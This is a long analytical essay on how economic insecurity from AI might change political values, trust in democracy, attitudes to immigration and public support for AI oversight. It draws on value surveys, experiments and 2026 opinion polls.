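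The studies cover different countries, and the first measures exposure by comparing the tasks in a job with the AI capabilities described in patents. Its survey rounds ran from 2016 to 2022, so almost all the answers predate ChatGPT. Differences between occupations are also hard to attribute to AI, because lawyers and programmers earned more than cleaners and voted differently long before AI could do any of their work. People in exposed jobs may oppose redistribution simply because they are well paid, and their opposition could weaken if their pay fell.

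*What is Work For?* (2026) instead asks workers in Denmark, India, Britain and the United States how much AI will threaten their jobs over the next ten years. The link between feeling threatened and expecting AI to harm politics varies markedly with what people want from work. Workers' answers measure insecurity better than an occupation's exposure score does, but anxious or pessimistic people may report both a threatened job and a gloomy view of politics.

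AI may also affect different places from those exposed to imports and earlier automation. In Spain, the radical right does better where labour-intensive industries cluster than in areas dominated by knowledge-based ones, according to King's College London's *How industry and geography play a role in support for radical right* (2026). If AI reduces professional employment, the losses will be concentrated in the knowledge-based areas, where the radical right has been weaker. Researchers could compare residents' values in these areas before and after local employers adopt AI, surveying the same people each time and using adoption by the same industries abroad as an instrument for local adoption.

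## Experiments and surveys on AI job threat and political attitudes

Researchers can study how people might react to AI taking jobs before it happens by telling a randomly chosen half of a sample that it will. Random selection should make the two halves similar in education, outlook and past votes. People in different regions or occupations are rarely this similar. But reading about job losses is a much milder experience than losing a job.

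### Trust in democracy

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) combines a European survey with two experiments. The 37,079 survey respondents, from 38 countries, thought on average that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, but only by a narrow margin. Their average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*.

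People who saw AI as a destroyer of jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, such as through discussions or civic participation. This held after the researchers controlled for people's politics, social background and attitudes to technology. A generally gloomy person might still give all these answers without one causing another. The interviews took place in April and May 2021 (Tognetti, 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*), a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared.

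The experiments tested whether believing that AI will eliminate jobs lowers trust in democracy. The researchers had 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States read about a future in which AI either eliminated more jobs than it created or did the opposite. In both countries, people who read about job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy than those who read about job gains, and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. Both samples were nationally representative, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. Their earlier preprint reported the same pattern among 400 Americans.

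The size of the effect is unclear. ScienceBlog calls it "very large" in Britain but gives no figure. The comparison is also between people who read bad news and people who read good news, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of bad news alone. Suppose people would rate their trust at 5.0 out of 10 after reading nothing, 4.8 after reading about lost jobs, and 5.4 after reading about new jobs. The gap would be 0.6 points, but the bad news would account for only 0.2.

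People can also lose trust in democratic institutions without caring less about democracy. Someone who thinks parliament has failed to protect workers may want ordinary people to have more say in government, which is one of the postmaterialist goals in Inglehart's four-goal question. The drop in willingness to engage is more worrying, because people who wanted more say would presumably try to use it. Even so, Inglehart and Norris's authoritarian reflex predicts that people will rally behind a strong leader, which is different from withdrawing from politics.

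Granulo and his co-authors think better communication could offset the effect. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests telling people that AI's future "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices". The experiments give some reason to think that beliefs about AI and jobs can change, but they compared two predictions about jobs and did not test this message. According to the University of Vienna's account, the research also did not examine the psychological mechanism behind the effect. If people lose trust because they feel powerless, hearing that voters can influence AI might restore it, but if they lose trust because they think politicians have let them down, hearing that politicians could have acted differently might make them angrier.

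### Why the cause of a layoff matters

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, asked more directly about strong leaders. Between December 2021 and January 2022, they asked 3,505 Americans to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees. One group read that the company was moving production abroad, another that new technology was replacing the workers, and a third that the company was going bankrupt.

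Participants then rated how good different politicians would be at preventing such layoffs. Support for authoritarian leaders was the average rating of three kinds of politician: one who does not feel bound by the rules, one who accepts that change sometimes requires force, and one who does whatever it takes for local people even if it upsets others in the country. Support for populist leaders was the average rating of a political outsider and a politician who listens to the people. The table shows how much the answers differed from those of the bankruptcy group, on scales from 0 to 10.

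| Answer | Production moves abroad | Technology replaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders should prevent such layoffs | +1.42 | +0.85 |
| Support for an authoritarian leader | +0.23 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Support for a populist leader | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |

Offshoring slightly increased support for authoritarian leaders, from an average of about 5.0 to 5.2, while automation had no clear effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for automation runs from about −0.10 to +0.22, so a small increase is possible. Baccini and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the effect of offshoring. It benefits foreign workers, whom people can see as a rival group. Voters may also think that only a leader willing to break rules could stop companies from leaving, or may want a strong leader when they feel they have lost control. The last two reasons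 could also apply to automation, so rivalry with foreign workers is the most natural explanation for the difference.

These results do not refute the authoritarian reflex, because every participant read about 1,000 people losing their jobs. If any threat to livelihoods makes people want a strong leader, support for one would have risen in all three groups, and comparing the groups would not have shown it. Participants also judged which leader would be most effective at preventing layoffs, and someone might think a ruthless politician would be effective without wanting to live under one.

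The experiment also does not rule out that automation helps authoritarian parties in practice. European regions that adopted more robots moved towards the radical right. Participants knew why the imaginary company was cutting jobs, but real voters may confuse the effects of technology with those of trade.

Automation may also lead people to give up on politics. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, studied federal elections from 2000 to 2016. Robots and Chinese imports reduced incomes by similar amounts, but turnout fell only in counties more exposed to robots. Their survey experiment suggested that the difference arose from people's beliefs about how effectively government could respond. This fits with Baccini's finding that Americans want leaders to prevent layoffs caused by technology, because people can think the government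 should act and still doubt that it can. The fall in turnout also makes it more plausible that the reluctance to engage seen in Granulo's experiments carries over into behaviour.

### Whether people turn against immigrants

People who fear losing work to machines might resent immigrants as competitors for the remaining jobs, or feel closer to them because machines threaten everyone. There is evidence for both reactions.

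*Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes studies by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz of Northwestern University. People more concerned about automation were more in favour of restricting immigration, and an experiment suggested that automation could make people discriminate more against immigrants when deciding on layoffs. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz proposed two reasons for this hostility: people may see immigrants as rivals for scarce resources, or as a threat to their group's way of life. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, however, cites research in which the threat of automation reduced prejudice by making people more aware of what all humans have in common. Which reaction is stronger may depend on whether people are choosing which worker to dismiss, which makes humans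 compete with each other, or comparing humans in general with machines, which puts all humans in one group.

Telling people about automation has sometimes not changed these attitudes. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs much more than immigration or trade did. They remained just as opposed to immigration and trade. This suggests that learning the real cause of job losses may not stop people from blaming foreigners, but it gives no sign that news about automation makes them more hostile.

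Asking people about their own worries had more effect. *How Economic Worries Affect Attitudes Towards Migration* (von Deylen, Wengström and Wichardt, 2026) reports a German experiment in which people were more sceptical of migration after reflecting on their economic concerns than after a task unrelated to the economy. Their universalism also tended to fall. A change in universalism is closer to Inglehart's claim than a change in opinion about a policy, and the result agrees with the Dutch panel, in which universalism lost importance when unemployment rose. The experiment brought to mind worries that people already had, so it cannot show what happens when someone who was secure becomes insecure.

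Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023. They grouped respondents by their beliefs about how generative AI affects companies, consumers and workers. The largest group (37.5 percent) expected AI to replace workers' skills, lower wages and reduce hiring. Another 33.5 percent thought it would make workers better at their jobs. The rest were unsure or expected little change.

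Respondents could choose up to three policies from a list, so they had to set priorities. People who expected AI to replace workers were more likely than those optimistic about AI to choose cuts in immigration, especially of low-skilled workers, as well as taxes and rules for AI. But they were less likely to choose trade restrictions, so they were not simply more hostile to everything foreign. People who expected AI to change little chose most policies less often than the other groups did, but this was not true of cuts in immigration, which suggests that fear of AI is not the only reason for wanting fewer immigrants.

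Americans who were pessimistic about AI were more likely than optimists to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, while Canadian pessimists were more likely than Canadian optimists to have voted for the left-wing New Democrats in 2021. Both elections preceded ChatGPT's release, so beliefs about generative AI are unlikely to have caused these votes. People's existing politics may have shaped their views of AI, or parties may appeal to people who already distrust what companies do with technology.

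### What people would lose besides pay

*What is Work For?*, by Julian Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, examines what work gives people besides money. In June and July 2026 the polling organisation More in Common, with support from Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About 40 percent of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers.

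Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers by what they rated most important in a job. The first row of the table shows the size of each group, and the second shows how many would refuse to leave their job for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary.

| | Purpose, learning or contribution | Pay and benefits | Community | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers | 33% | 26% | 23% | 17% |
| Would refuse 120% of salary | 23% | 14% | 17% | 17% |

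The figures probably understate how many people work mainly for money. About a third of these workers gave two or three motives the same top rating, and Jacobs broke ties in favour of the motive that fewer people rate so highly. Someone who rated pay and community equally highly could therefore count as working for community.

The survey offered workers a guaranteed income if they left their jobs, starting at 60 percent of their salary and rising in steps of 10 percentage points. A slight majority would have left by 80 percent and about three-quarters by 100 percent, but a fifth of all workers refused even 120 percent. In India, where the online sample was unusually educated and urban, 29 percent refused, compared with 16 to 18 percent in the other countries. The choice was hypothetical, and some people who refused may have expected a pay rise or doubted that the guarantee would last. Jacobs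 found little sign that expected pay rises explain the refusals. Low earners refused about as often as high earners, and young workers, who usually have more pay rises ahead of them, tended to accept lower offers than older ones.

Jacobs's model shows why replacing someone's pay may not replace everything that the job provided:

income needed to leave = pay + value of the job's other rewards − value of what one would do instead

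Suppose a nurse earns £35,000 a year. She values the purpose and company of her job at £12,000 a year, and the extra time she would have with her family without it at £5,000. She would need £42,000 a year to leave voluntarily. If AI took her job and the government paid her £35,000, her income would be the same, but she would feel £7,000 worse off. A colleague who valued his free time more than the job's other rewards would be better off. Most workers in the survey resemble the colleague, so a basic income could leave many people satisfied while a substantial minority felt a real loss.

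That minority could be larger in an economy where AI had made work scarce. Workers motivated by status accepted the lowest offers, and 55 percent of them said that if they lost their job and had a basic income, they would look for other paid work or start a business. They may have seen the income as a chance to find a better position. If AI had taken those positions too, the same payment would be worth less to them. Being replaced may also hurt more than choosing to leave, since people who leave by choice know their employer still wanted them. But some of what work provides might survive without paid jobs. Among people who worked mainly for purpose, 57 percent said they would volunteer or care for others.

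Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry also tended to expect it to harm their country's politics. The link was somewhat stronger among those who valued work for more than money. For each standard deviation increase in expected harm to jobs, expected political harm was higher by 0.41 standard deviations among workers motivated by pay and by 0.48 to 0.54 in the other groups.

This correlation does not show that fear for an industry causes political pessimism, especially since both answers came from similar questions about whether AI's effects would be positive or negative. The result also depends on how Jacobs measured the threat. People who thought AI was likely to replace their own job were less worried about its effect on politics, and this link was strongest among those motivated by status. Many of them may be enthusiasts who expect AI to improve their work. Among workers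 who expected AI to replace their job, 54 percent of those motivated by status thought it would increase the amount of work in their industry, compared with 23 percent of those motivated by pay.

The survey offers little evidence that fear of AI already leads people to support right-wing populists. In all four groups, workers who expected AI to harm their industry were no more likely to intend to vote for right-wing or populist parties, and those motivated by purpose or status were less likely to. In Britain, where the survey included extra questions, workers who feared for their industry were more likely to think the system was rigged in favour of the rich and powerful. Those motivated by purpose or pay also wanted more redistribution. British workers who had lost their jobs reacted similarly.

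### Attitudes measured minutes after reading a text

Inglehart's theory is about priorities that people keep for years, while these experiments mostly record people's opinions shortly after they read a text. Someone who has just read about mass layoffs may trust the government less for an hour and then return to their earlier opinion, as people whose answers change in panel studies often do. The change could also be the start of a lasting one, but researchers cannot tell from a single session.

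Opinions about AI and jobs seem especially easy to influence. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that public opinion on the subject is unsettled and that survey wording affects the answers. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that telling Americans and Germans what researchers expect from automation made them less worried about it. The effect on the policies people wanted depended on their prior beliefs, and some people moved in opposite directions. An experiment may therefore show no average effect because real changes cancel out.

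Political views may also change after an experiment involving AI for reasons other than insecurity. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 British adults and had some of them use generative AI. Those who used it did not feel their jobs were at greater risk, and they became more positive about the technology, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Before attributing a change in values to fear, researchers would need to show that the experiment made people feel less secure.

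Reading about a threat to jobs may also affect people less than a real loss of income would. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 Americans that transformative AI might arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, earlier dates made people only slightly more anxious about their jobs and hardly changed their support for retraining or a basic income. Someone who has read about AI and jobs for years learns little from one more forecast, and reading it doesn't reduce their income.

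A better experiment would include a group that reads nothing about jobs, and would ask everyone to rank goals such as free speech, order and secure employment. Months later, the researchers would ask the same people again in what looked like an unrelated survey. If the rankings had returned to where they started, the text would have changed only what people were thinking about that day. A lasting change would be the kind Inglehart predicted, though probably much smaller than the change that years without secure work would cause.

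## What the evidence predicts for an economy of falling wages

Suppose real wages halve over ten years while output per head grows by 3 percent a year. Wages then fall by 6.7 percent a year, about as fast as Russian incomes fell after 1989. If workers start with 60 of the economy's 100 units of output and employment doesn't change, they end with 30 of 134. Everyone else's income rises from 40 units to 104.

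The estimates below are illustrative and depend on round numbers. They use the share of postmaterialists minus the share of materialists, starting from zero, which is roughly where six Western European countries stood in 2006.

### Three illustrative estimates

In 2008 Inglehart put the correlation between income per head and a country's average score at 0.64. To convert this into points, suppose that the standard deviation between countries is $8,000 for income and 25 points for the balance. If income falls from $20,000 to $10,000 per head, the predicted change in the balance is

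0.64 × (25 ÷ 8,000) × (−10,000) = −20 points

This estimate comes from comparing countries that have been rich or poor for generations, so it suggests where values might end up eventually rather than after ten years. It also depends on whether income is measured by wages or by output. Output per head rises by 34 percent in the scenario, and the same formula applied to output predicts a rise of about 14 points in the balance. Wages are the better measure if values follow people's sense of security, as Inglehart argues.

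Comparing income groups within a country provides a rough check. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) divides respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, which has long tracked American attitudes, into four groups by family income. In the group with a median income of $56,000, 61 percent said that same-sex relations are not wrong at all. In the group with a median of $31,000, about 45 percent lower, 54 percent did. Education probably explains some of this seven-point difference. Ghenis uses the same pattern to suggest that abundance from AI could make people more liberal. That prediction is compatible with Inglehart's, because Ghenis assumes that ordinary people would receive the extra income.

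The 20-point change would happen only if income affects values, and researchers disagree about that. *The Dynamics of Democracy, Development and Cultural Values* (Spaiser, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2014) compared many equations for 65 countries between 1981 and 2006. The best one predicted growth in emancipative values (support for free choice and equal opportunity) from human rights and the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The index uses the logarithm of income, so halving income in a rich country would lower the index by only about 4 percent if schooling and life expectancy stayed the same.

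*Emancipating Sexuality* finds that in fifty societies, over ten years or more, emancipative values changed along with people's life opportunities but not with their civic entitlements. This agrees with Spaiser and colleagues' findings on living conditions but not on rights. *Cultures and Persons* summarises a test by Welzel in 49 nations, in which rising wealth predicted more emancipative values and rising emancipative values predicted more wealth. Welzel filled gaps in the early data by extending later trends backwards, which makes it less certain which change came first. None of these studies concerns a rich country whose wages fell for a decade.

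Past recessions are a better guide to the first few years. The recession of the 1970s lowered the balance by more than eight points in every generation, so a drop of ten points is a reasonable starting estimate. The drop could be larger, because that recession cost Europeans far less than half their pay. But it could also be smaller, since British workers who lost nearly half their pay along with their jobs showed no lasting move towards fringe parties.

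The measured dip would also depend on whether real wages halved through rising prices or pay cuts, even though the loss would be the same. If prices doubled over ten years while pay stayed the same, inflation would average 7 percent, and many people would choose "fighting rising prices" as a national goal. If employers halved pay while prices stayed the same, few would, and the index might hardly move.

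Other threats have had short-lived effects too. Finnish adolescents considered security more important within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland*. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* reports that they soon returned to their earlier answers.

Generational replacement is much slower. Suppose that 2 percent of adults die each year and young people take their place, and that these newcomers score 20 points lower than the people they replace. Over ten years, the average changes by

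10 × 0.02 × (−20) = −4 points

Even this may overstate the change in the first decade, because someone who turns 18 in the second year of the decline grew up almost entirely in secure times. If the gap between newcomers and the people they replace grows steadily from zero to 20 points over the decade, the average falls by only two points.

| Basis of the estimate | Change in the balance | Timing | If wages recover |
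|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between countries | −20 | Several decades | Slow return |
| Past recessions | −10 | A few years | Return within a few years |
| Generational replacement | −2 to −4 | Ten years | Lasts as long as the affected generation |

The 20 points describe a possible end state, so they do not add to the other figures. The recession dip and the larger replacement estimate together lower the balance by 14 points after ten years. If 60 percent of people had mixed values, about 27 percent would be materialists and 13 percent postmaterialists. That two-to-one ratio would be a large change from an even split, but the ratio in the early 1970s was four to one.

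Ten of those 14 points come from the dip. A fast transition would therefore affect values mainly through period effects, which have faded in the past when conditions improved. If wages recovered in the eleventh year, the balance should return to about −4 within a few years.

### How well value forecasts have done

Researchers have tried more formal methods, and some have checked their forecasts against later surveys. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, base their forecasts on the arguments for each opinion. They asked people which arguments could justify each side of an issue. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if appeals to harm, fairness and liberty, which both liberals and conservatives accept, support it better than they support the opposite view. Support then changes at a steady rate:

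future log-odds = current log-odds + (α + β × argument advantage) × time

The odds are the share of people who agree divided by the share who disagree, and α and β are numbers estimated from past trends. If the part in brackets is 0.05 a year, for example, support rises from 50 to 62 percent in ten years.

Using survey data up to 2010, Strimling and colleagues predicted support for 63 opinions in 2018 with a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points. Extending past trends gave an error of 5.3 points, and assuming no change gave 6.7. Over two years, their method did no better than extending trends. The test was not entirely blind, because they measured the arguments after 2010, when some of the changes in opinion might already have affected which arguments people found natural.

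The equation doesn't include wages, so its forecast is the same whether they double or halve. That could be a serious omission. But wages may matter little here, which could explain why acceptance of homosexuality kept spreading in Western Europe during two decades in which security did not improve. If arguments drive such changes, falling wages might make people worry more about money without making them less tolerant.

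Ghenis gave language models earlier results from the General Social Survey and asked them to predict later ones. For 16 questions, a model that received data up to 2010 predicted the 2024 answers with an average error of 6.4 points, while assuming no change gave an average error of 9.2. Ghenis reports that the model got the direction of change right on 15 questions, but two are marked wrong in his table. The model's training data ran until September 2021, so it may have already learned about much of the change it was supposed to predict.

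GPT-4o, a newer model, failed a stricter test. With training data up to October 2023, it predicted that 69 percent of Americans would say in 2024 that same-sex relations are not wrong at all. The actual figure was 55 percent, down from 62 percent in 2021 after three decades of rising acceptance. Acceptance fell in every age group, including by ten points among people aged 18 to 29. The survey moved mostly online during this period, which may account for part of the fall. Even so, the seven-point drop is nearly as large as the dip assumed above for halved wages, and it happened while unemployment was low, though prices had risen quickly.

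Such reversals are hard to predict partly because there are few to learn from. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tracked 40 countries through World Values Survey interviews from about 1999 to 2023. Six clearly reversed course: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Ten moved in a consistent direction, four hardly moved, and the evidence for the other twenty was ambiguous. Reversals could go in either direction, so not all six are cases of growing intolerance. Four language models asked to reconstruct the six reversals succeeded in only four of 24 attempts.

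Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained models on the past answers of social groups in China and the United States and added news events that might have influenced them. This improved predictions by up to 31 percent on familiar questions and 34 percent on new ones, compared with untrained models. Younger groups were more sensitive to outside change, as the socialization hypothesis suggests. But the researchers recorded only each group's most common answer, so agreement within a group could fall from 90 to 51 percent without changing the data. They also had only three survey waves per country, too few to include a long economic decline.

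Human experts have not done much better. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a tournament in which 86 teams of researchers predicted American trends in areas such as political polarisation, racial bias and life satisfaction for the year from May 2020. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or members of the public. They significantly beat all three statistical rules on only one of 12 measures. In a second tournament six months later, with newer data, teams did so on five. The first tournament began just after the pandemic had disrupted society, so it is a useful warning about forecasts for an AI transition.

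*What can we learn from the empirical social science*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic problem. Postmaterialism makes sense in retrospect, but nobody could have predicted it from earlier history, because no society had been so secure before. Inglehart forecast the shift successfully in 1971, but only after he had seen that young Europeans already differed from their elders. An economy that grows while most people's work loses value would be just as new, and we can't yet observe the values of people who grew up in one.

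### How an AI transition would differ from past scarcity

In the past, severe scarcity usually came with national poverty, as in Russia in the 1990s. In the scenario, the government could restore workers' old income with 30 of the economy's 134 units, about 22 percent of output, and the owners of capital and land would still have nearly twice as much as before. Hospitals, schools and police could keep working. Values should therefore change less than after a national collapse. In Western Europe before 2006, slow income growth stopped the movement towards postmaterialism but barely reversed it, which supports this prediction.

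The decline of American postmaterialism suggests that people may also resent hardship more when others are getting rich. We can be moderately confident that abundance would reduce the effect if governments share it, but not otherwise.

AI would also affect better-educated workers, a large share of whom are postmaterialists. A group that is 40 percent postmaterialist can change much more than one that is 5 percent. Many of these workers also expect to benefit from AI. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that people highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and job prospects, so a fall in wages would disappoint them as well as make them poorer. However, an analysis of an OECD survey, described in IFOW's *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State*, found anxiety about automation at all levels of education.

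Education may protect people's values even if their pay falls. Jerg (2023), in *New forms of economic risk and political attitudes*, analysed about 150,000 answers from workers in 21 European countries. On a scale from 0 to 10, people with the least schooling trusted strangers 0.67 points less than those with the most, after controlling for income and other characteristics. Each unit of automation risk lowered trust by only 0.14 to 0.18 points, depending on the measure. If schooling itself makes people more trusting, a lawyer whose fees halved would keep most of that extra trust. Educated workers could therefore react more strongly or more weakly than factory workers did, and the evidence gives little reason to prefer either guess.

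The fall in wages might also never end. This is the clearest reason to expect a larger change than past recessions produced, because the dip fades only if conditions recover. After 25 years of low wages, replacement alone would have lowered the balance by ten points, as much as the initial dip. But people might adapt, since the well-being of British workers who lost their jobs recovered even though their pay did not. It is fairly certain that a permanent fall would have longer-lasting effects than a temporary one, but their size is much less certain.

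AI's influence on culture is harder to judge. Daryani and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested described societies as more inclined to self-expression than surveys show. The differences ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 units on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. For many countries, the models' descriptions also resembled surveys from several years earlier more closely than the latest ones. If people rely on such models to learn what their neighbours think, they might underestimate a shift towards intolerance and feel less pressure to join it.

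But the study measured how models describe societies, not whether those descriptions influence anyone. Companies and governments can also change a model's answers, and people may distrust a system that describes a more tolerant country than the one they see. AI could raise or lower the estimate, so any correction for it would be a guess.

### What welfare states protect

Unemployment benefits seem to protect trust in strangers better than political trust. Using nine rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2018, Jerg found that workers whose jobs were easier to automate had less trust in strangers and in parliament, politicians and parties. Trust in strangers is part of Inglehart's self-expression dimension. The link between automation risk and distrust of strangers was weaker in countries where unemployed people still received a larger share of their former income after a year.

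Generous benefits did not weaken the link between automation risk and distrust of politicians. Spending on retraining and help finding work had no significant effect on either kind of trust. One possible explanation is that benefits make neighbours less threatening as competitors but do not stop people from blaming politicians for what is happening to their jobs.

Other research that Jerg reviews is similarly mixed. Gingrich found that people at risk from automation were more likely to vote for populist parties, and that a more generous welfare state made little difference to this. Giustozzi and Gangl found that unemployment was linked to a greater loss of political trust in countries with more generous welfare systems, perhaps because being out of work carries more stigma there.

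The Loop's *How welfare state policies prevent the insecure from voting far right* is more optimistic. It matches policies to six groups, including pensioners, low-paid workers and the unemployed. Employment protection laws, for example, help only people with permanent contracts, so they would do little for graduates whom employers never hire because AI does beginners' work, even if they protected older workers well.

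Trust may also affect how secure people feel. *Political trust as a coping-mechanism for economic risks* (2025) finds in panel data that people with more political trust perceive less economic risk, especially if they believe strongly in the welfare state. Part of the link that Jerg found could therefore come from trust affecting perceived risk, though this is less likely when automation risk is measured by workers' occupations rather than their fears. The finding also implies that the same payment would reassure people less where they distrust the government. If automation lowers political trust and benefits don't restore it, people may doubt that the benefits will last.

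### Low wages, lost income and lost status

The effect of halved wages would depend on which of these losses people suffered. The ranges below are judgements that start from the earlier estimates, not confidence intervals.

| Outcome after ten years | Sense of security | Change in the balance | Other likely reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wages, reliable transfers | Mostly intact | 0 to −5 | Less trust in politicians |
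| Low wages, no transfers | Widely lost | −10 to −20 | Less trust in strangers, more demand for redistribution |
| Secure income, lost status | Mostly intact | About 0 | More support for nationalist parties |

Reliable transfers would remove most of the pressure that the scarcity hypothesis describes. But if every election put the payments at risk, the outcome could come to resemble the one without transfers.

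Without transfers, people would have the strongest reasons to put material needs first. Even then, they might not become more authoritarian. Job loss and recessions have increased demand for redistribution more consistently than support for strong leaders, and in this scenario there would be a great deal to redistribute. The American experiment on layoffs suggests that the risk of authoritarianism would be greatest if politicians persuaded people that immigrants or a foreign country had caused their losses.

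Lost status is the hardest case for Inglehart's theory. A former accountant with a guaranteed income might feel financially secure and still resent a society that no longer needs her skills. She might turn to the populist right, as some routine workers did when they felt they were falling behind. Inglehart's four-goal question would probably miss this reaction, because she could still rank free speech first while voting for a party that promises to restore her status.

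## How economic insecurity affects support for AI oversight

A government could restrain AI by taxing companies that replace workers with software, requiring developers to pass safety tests, or halting work on more powerful systems. Polls often treat support for any of these policies as support for regulating AI, but the policies address different fears. A tax on automation might save a translator's job without making AI any safer. A safety test might stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, but the model could still take the translator's job. A slowdown could help with both problems, but it would also delay any benefits AI brings. AI oversight means public rules and institutions that check, limit or halt AI systems and their developers, so it does not include paying people who lose their jobs.

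Support for different AI policies can move in opposite directions. Haslberger and colleagues ran an experiment in Britain in July 2023 in which people who used ChatGPT became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it, but more likely to want the government to provide retraining. A poll that combined support for limits and support for retraining into one measure might have found no change.

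### How insecure people might react

Economic insecurity could increase support for AI oversight because AI is the source of the threat. It could also reduce support. Under Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis, people who need money give other goals less priority, so they may see a safety rule that delays new jobs or higher incomes as a luxury. Politicians can also argue that a cautious country will fall behind China. Some people might withdraw from politics because they decide they can't make a difference. Inglehart and Norris's authoritarian reflex suggests that frightened voters might instead let a strong leader take charge of AI. Such a leader might control AI companies strictly, but this would not be oversight if nobody could check the leader.

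A person can also have good reason to support a slowdown at one time and oppose it at another. Suppose a translator earns £30,000 a year and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will end her work next year, leaving her with £10,000 in benefits. A one-year pause that removed this risk would be worth 0.5 × £20,000 = £10,000 to her. Suppose instead that she has already lost the work and lives on a payment of £15,000, which the government funds by taxing AI companies. If the payment grows by 20 percent a year along with the industry, a one-year pause would cost her £3,000. These calculations leave out any danger from AI itself, which would be a reason to pause in both cases.

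### Support for safety rules in 2026

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a survey of American adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes another from the same week by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) gives more results from the AP-NORC poll.

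| Policy or aim | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting workers is a very or extremely important aim for government | AP-NORC | About 80% |
| Keeping AI under human control is a very or extremely important aim for government | AP-NORC | About 80% |
| AI companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac | 86% |
| AI companies should slow down | Quinnipiac | 47% |
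| AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac | 30% |

Protecting jobs and regulating for safety are about equally popular. Most people also want slower development, but fewer than a third want it to stop. These answers do not show which aim people would give up first, because AP-NORC asked them to rate each one separately, so they could call every aim very important.

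Some polls have presented a trade-off between AI safety and speed. The Quinnipiac question about safety standards mentioned that they might slow development. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81 percent in the same poll put safety before innovation and 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, but that the poll did not establish which of these people would put first. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) reports a more direct choice, in which about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

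In these polls, respondents weighed safety against speed, innovation and national advantage, but not against their own pay. Someone might accept a delay to a product she has never used but object to a delay in a payment that covers her rent. The polls also took place while American unemployment was about 4 percent and pay was still rising. They are therefore good evidence that Americans want safety rules in fairly secure times, but we can't infer much from them about what Americans would want if wages halved.

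### Whether the most worried groups want the most regulation

If fear of losing work increases support for oversight, groups that worry more about their jobs might also support regulation more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a rough comparison. In February and March 2026, the centre asked 1,330 American adults whether they worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, and whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The table's figures for worry exclude people who were not working.

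| Group | Worried about job or hours | Government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 48% | 77% |
| Independents | 48% | 61% |
| Republicans | 30% | 53% |
| Aged 18–29 | 33% | 70% |
| Aged 30–49 | 48% | 57% |
| Aged 50–64 | 40% | 65% |
| Aged 65 and over | 30% | 73% |

Democrats were more worried than Republicans and more supportive of regulation. Among age groups, however, the more worried a group was, the less likely it was to want more regulation. Party and age also affect views on regulation in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of worry. Worried people aged 30 to 49 may still want more regulation than others their age.

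Experience with AI might explain part of this. Heavy users of AI were slightly more worried about their work than people who never used it (31 percent compared with 26 percent, counting everyone), but fewer of them thought the government had done too little (60 percent compared with 67 percent). This is consistent with the British experiment, in which using ChatGPT made people less inclined to limit AI. People whose jobs are most exposed to AI often use it most, so familiarity with AI could offset some of the demand for oversight that insecurity creates.

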